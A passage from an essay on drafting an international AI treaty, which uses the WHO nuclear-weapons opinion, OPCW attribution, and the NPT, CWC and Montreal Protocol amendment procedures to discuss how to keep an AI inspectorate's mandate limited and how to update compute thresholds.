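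Governments faced a similar choice in early 1963, when the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviet government regarded inspections as an opportunity for espionage. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, not the results of technical calculation. The treaty the two governments signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which needed intrusive inspection.

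A similar compromise for AI would limit large training runs and leave small experiments uninspected. This would keep inspections tolerable, but automated AI research consists largely of small experiments. To govern that research, a drafter may have to settle for weaker powers, such as required reports and staff interviews, and accept that a determined state could hide a good deal.

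## Keeping the mandate limited and changing it when needed

An inspectorate can outgrow its mandate because its staff keep finding related problems, which some of its members then want it to solve. A government that fears this may insist that every party consent to any change in the treaty. The definitions would then go out of date, and within a few years a limit of 10^25 FLOP could miss the models it was written for. But if a small committee can easily change the definitions, it can also use them to widen the treaty's scope. The drafter has to decide how hard each part of the treaty should be to change.

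### The powers an organisation has by law

In May 1993 the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The assembly reasoned that no health service could cope with even one nuclear explosion, so prevention was the only remedy, and prevention required clarity about the law. The judges refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, according to the ICJ's *Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*, a UN summary.

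A UN agency may ask the International Court of Justice only about legal questions that arise within the scope of its activities. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and prepare to help the victims. But the WHO could do this work without knowing whether a nuclear attack was lawful, because the injuries would be the same either way.

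The Court based this on what it called the "principle of speciality". Unlike a state, which has general powers, an international organisation has only the powers its members give it for the purposes they have chosen. The WHO's assembly had passed its request by the required majority, but the Court held that following the correct voting procedure could not give the organisation a power it lacked.

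The older doctrine of implied powers can make a mandate harder to limit, because it gives an organization powers that its charter does not state. After gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator, in September 1948, the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harming its staff. The UN Charter does not expressly provide for such claims, but the court allowed them in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). It held that the UN also has powers that come "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The judges thought the UN could hardly work if every claim needed joint action by 58 or more foreign ministries. Judge Hackworth dissented because he saw no such necessity. "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied,"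 he wrote, in a passage quoted in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations*.

The Court applied both doctrines in 1996. It accepted that organisations have implied powers, but found that the WHO's purposes did not imply the power at issue. The powers a body can claim therefore depend heavily on how its treaty words its purpose. An AI body created "to reduce the risks of advanced AI" could argue that it needs to inspect chip factories, interview researchers and restrict sales of laboratory equipment. One created "to verify that no party trains a model above the limit in Annex A" might still claim access to the chip factories' records, but could hardly claim a say over laboratory equipment.

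### How the chemical weapons inspectorate gained a task

The OPCW's powers grew in 2018, although its subject stayed the same. Its fact-finding mission in Syria established whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a separate investigation, run jointly by the UN and the OPCW, to name the culprits. The investigation blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017, as The Trench recounts.

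Britain and its allies then called a special session of the OPCW's members in June 2018, three months after the novichok attack in Salisbury. They proposed that the OPCW's staff should identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria, and that its head could, on request, help any other member identify attackers on its territory. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a chapter in an arms control yearbook. It needed two-thirds of the votes cast, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018) reports, and got 77 per cent. But the convention had 193 members, so fewer than half voted for it.

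The decision itself, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), sets out the supporters' legal case, citing articles under which the members' conference may decide any matter within the convention's scope and must review compliance. Russia's delegate replied that the convention gave no part of the OPCW a mandate to assign blame, and that members could create one only by amending the treaty. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov*, added that attribution belongs to the Security Council, because only the Council may take coercive measures against states. Syria also denied that the decision had any basis in the convention, in Al-Sabbagh (2018), *Explanation of Vote*. Doubters with less at stake included India and South Africa, which voted against the decision, and Malaysia, whose ambassador later called it a "rushed job".

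The supporters had a better case than the WHO did in 1996. A state that uses chemical weapons breaks the convention, so members can hardly review compliance without asking who used them. Naming a culprit is also different from punishing one, even if sanctions often follow. Still, the convention describes inspections in great detail and does not expressly give anyone the task of naming attackers. Under the 1996 reasoning, the size of the majority does not settle whether the OPCW had the power to name them, and no court has ruled on the question.

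The decision also made the OPCW harder to run. In October 2018 its Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included the new work. That was one vote short of the required two-thirds of its 41 members. The full conference passed the budget in November by 99 votes to 27, but the review conference that followed ended without an agreed report.

A body that collects reports of AI-enabled cyberattacks will sooner or later face demands to say which government was responsible. The treaty should state whether the body may name culprits. A clause that only excluded certain subjects would not settle this, because cyberattacks would already be within the mandate.

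### Three ways to change a treaty

| Rules being changed | Who has to agree | Which parties the change binds |
|---|---|---|
| Any article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | A majority of all parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board | Only those that ratify it |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists and most technical annexes | Everyone, by not objecting within 90 days of the Executive Council's recommendation; otherwise two-thirds of the votes at the conference | All |
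| The Montreal Protocol's limits on chemicals it already covers | Everyone if possible; otherwise two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both developing and developed countries | All |

The NPT's parties have never amended it, and a country that disliked an amendment could refuse to ratify it and carry on under the old text. That is partly why inspectors got wider access through a separate, voluntary Additional Protocol.

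The Chemical Weapons Convention is similarly strict about its main articles, where a single vote against defeats an amendment. A simpler procedure covers administrative and technical matters and every change to the lists of chemicals. The negotiators excluded some annex provisions from this procedure, including definitions that relate only to challenge inspections, presumably because a small change there could expose a state's secrets.

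Even the simpler route was slow when members added novichoks, taking nearly 20 months from proposal to taking effect. In April 2018 the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that everything on Schedule 1 had been public for more than 35 years, and that an unlisted poison might surprise members. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding novichoks that October. Russia objected at first but agreed after others accepted additions of its own, according to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. Members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019), and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

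The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They used a procedure called adjustment, which binds every party after six months, with no need for ratification. They have reached consensus each time, but a country that wants to hold out knows the others could outvote it.

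Adjustment works only for chemicals the protocol already covers. To limit hydrofluorocarbons, the parties needed a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. An AI treaty could copy this division by letting a majority change a threshold but requiring an amendment to add a subject.

### How a compute threshold ages

Suppose that a treaty covers training above 10^25 FLOP because, when governments sign it, building a system with some dangerous ability takes that much compute. As training methods improve, developers will need less. To keep covering the same system, the limit has to fall:

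new limit = 10^25 ÷ (yearly reduction factor)^(years since signing)

| Years since signing | Limit if the compute needed falls threefold a year | Limit if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold estimate in their treaty plan. It also fits Ho and colleagues (2024), who found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95 per cent range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Sixfold is a little beyond the fast end of that range, so it is better treated as a pessimistic case than as a forecast. A drafter should still plan for it, since AI now does some of the research that reduces compute needs.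 Ho and colleagues measured performance by how well models predict text, so the rate for a particular dangerous skill could be quite different.

The novichok listing took 20 months to agree and bring into force. If a new threshold took as long, the old one would by then be about six times too high at the threefold yearly rate, and about 20 times too high at the sixfold rate.

Some thresholds have to rise instead. A reporting rule meant to cover only the few leading models needs a higher threshold as companies use more compute on them, or it will soon cover hundreds of ordinary models. The treaty should therefore record the purpose of each threshold. Otherwise, one government will propose raising it and another lowering it, and both will describe the change as an update.

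Lowering a threshold also widens the treaty's reach, because smaller clusters can then break it. After two years of threefold annual improvement, inspectors would have to look for clusters of about 90 chips instead of 800, even though nobody had added a subject to the mandate. Updating the definition to keep it from becoming outdated therefore also expands the mandate.

The limit could fall automatically, for instance to a third of its previous level each year, unless the parties vote otherwise. A state that wanted to delay would then have to win a vote instead of blocking one. However, if the limit needed to fall to a sixth each year, it would be four times too high after two years. The body could correct it by testing smaller models every year to see which have the dangerous ability. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It provides for such tests, and the results would inform changes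 to its thresholds.

### Drafting options and their weaknesses

That draft makes some of its rules very easy to update. The head of its agency could change the training thresholds, the minimum cluster size and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the 15-member council approved it by a majority of those present and voting. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough. The main text, by contrast, could change only if no party voted against the amendment.

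Six governments could act quickly in an emergency, but they could also outlaw a field of computer science worldwide, because the boundaries of restricted research determine much of what the treaty forbids. A safer design would put a closed list of subjects in the main text and only measurable quantities in the annexes, within a fixed range. If the range were 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP, a limit that started at 10^25 would reach the bottom after about four years if it fell threefold a year, or about two and a half if it fell sixfold. To lower it further, the parties would need a full amendment, which a single government might be able to block.

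How the treaty counts a supermajority can matter more than the size of the supermajority it requires. The OPCW's 2018 decision would have passed even if it had needed three-quarters of the votes cast. If it had needed two-thirds of all members, or 129 votes, it would have fallen 47 votes short. The Montreal Protocol's double majority could suit AI, with one majority among states that have frontier laboratories and another among the rest. But if the first group had only two or three states, each would have something close to a veto. Requiring consensus is even worse for technical lists. Wasil and colleagues note that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the export control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods.

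An expiry date forces members to decide whether to renew a power, but anyone who can block renewal can end the power. Russia ended the joint investigation in Syria this way. The work then moved permanently into the OPCW, so an expiry date meant to limit one body led another to grow. The NPT's approach worked better. It required a decision after 25 years, by a majority of the parties, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. Expiry dates with renewal by majority vote suit new or experimental powers, such as stationing inspectors inside a company. They are riskier for the main prohibition, since states might prepare for the day it ended.

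Judicial review would let a court decide whether the body had exceeded its mandate. The WHO waited nearly three years for an answer from the International Court of Justice, whose advisory opinions are not binding. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only the conference or the Executive Council can put a question to the Court, and they need the UN General Assembly's authorisation. A majority that has just voted itself a new power is unlikely to request an opinion on whether it was allowed to. An AI treaty could instead let any fifth of the parties bring a case before a small standing panel of judges, with a deadline of perhaps 90 days. Some states would use this to delay decisions they disliked, so the treaty would have to say whether a decision applies while the case is pending. A powerful state might also ignore a ruling against it.

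### Excluded subjects and where they go

An express list of excluded subjects can reassure governments, but it carries a risk of its own. Lawyers may argue that anything missing from the list must be included, much as Russia's envoy argued from the chemical lists in the Navalny case. A clause that guards against this, and uses some of the other options, might read:

> 1. The Agency shall deal only with the subjects in Article 2 and use only the powers in Article 3. Adding to either requires an amendment.
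> 2. The Conference may change the threshold in Annex A by a vote of two-thirds of all Parties, within the range 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP.
> 3. The Agency shall make no rules on political speech, privacy, copyright, employment or competition between companies. Omitting a subject from this list does not give the Agency authority over it.
> 4. Nothing in this treaty prevents a Party from regulating AI more strictly, or another organisation from dealing with the subjects in paragraph 3.

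Under this clause, the Conference could lower the threshold to 10^24 over the objections of a third of the parties. It could not name the governments behind cyberattacks unless Article 3 allowed it. The agency might still claim minor implied powers, such as hiring outside experts. Paragraph 3 would cause disputes over borderline cases. For example, a limit on who may train large models affects competition between companies even if nobody calls it a competition rule. The agency would therefore need permission to study and report such effects, as the WHO may study the effects of nuclear weapons without ruling on whether the weapons are lawful.

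Paragraph 4 is meant to stop a government or company from claiming that the treaty permits whatever it leaves out. An exclusion should decide only which institution deals with a subject. The Court took this view in 1996, when it explained that questions about armaments belong to the UN itself and not to its specialised agencies. ICJ's *Legality of the threat of use of nuclear weapons* (1996) describes how the Court declined to answer the WHO's question but, on the same day, answered one about nuclear weapons that the General Assembly had asked in December 1994. That answer was incomplete because the judges could not decide whether a state could lawfully use such weapons when its survival was at stake.

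Other institutions already deal with most of the subjects that an AI treaty leaves out. National courts hear bias cases, for example, and the Geneva talks cover autonomous weapons. For mass surveillance or the use of AI to seize power, people in some countries would have little beyond UN debates. A drafter should tell the negotiators this openly, because leaving a problem to national governments can mean leaving it to the government that causes it.

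If states later agree to act on one of these subjects, they can add it through a separate protocol that binds only those that join. The working groups that Bayer hopes to add to her organisation could begin this way. Like the Additional Protocol, such a protocol would not cover the most reluctant states, but they could not complain that the body had taken on the subject without their consent. The protocol's members should pay for the extra work, so that states outside it have no reason to block the main budget.
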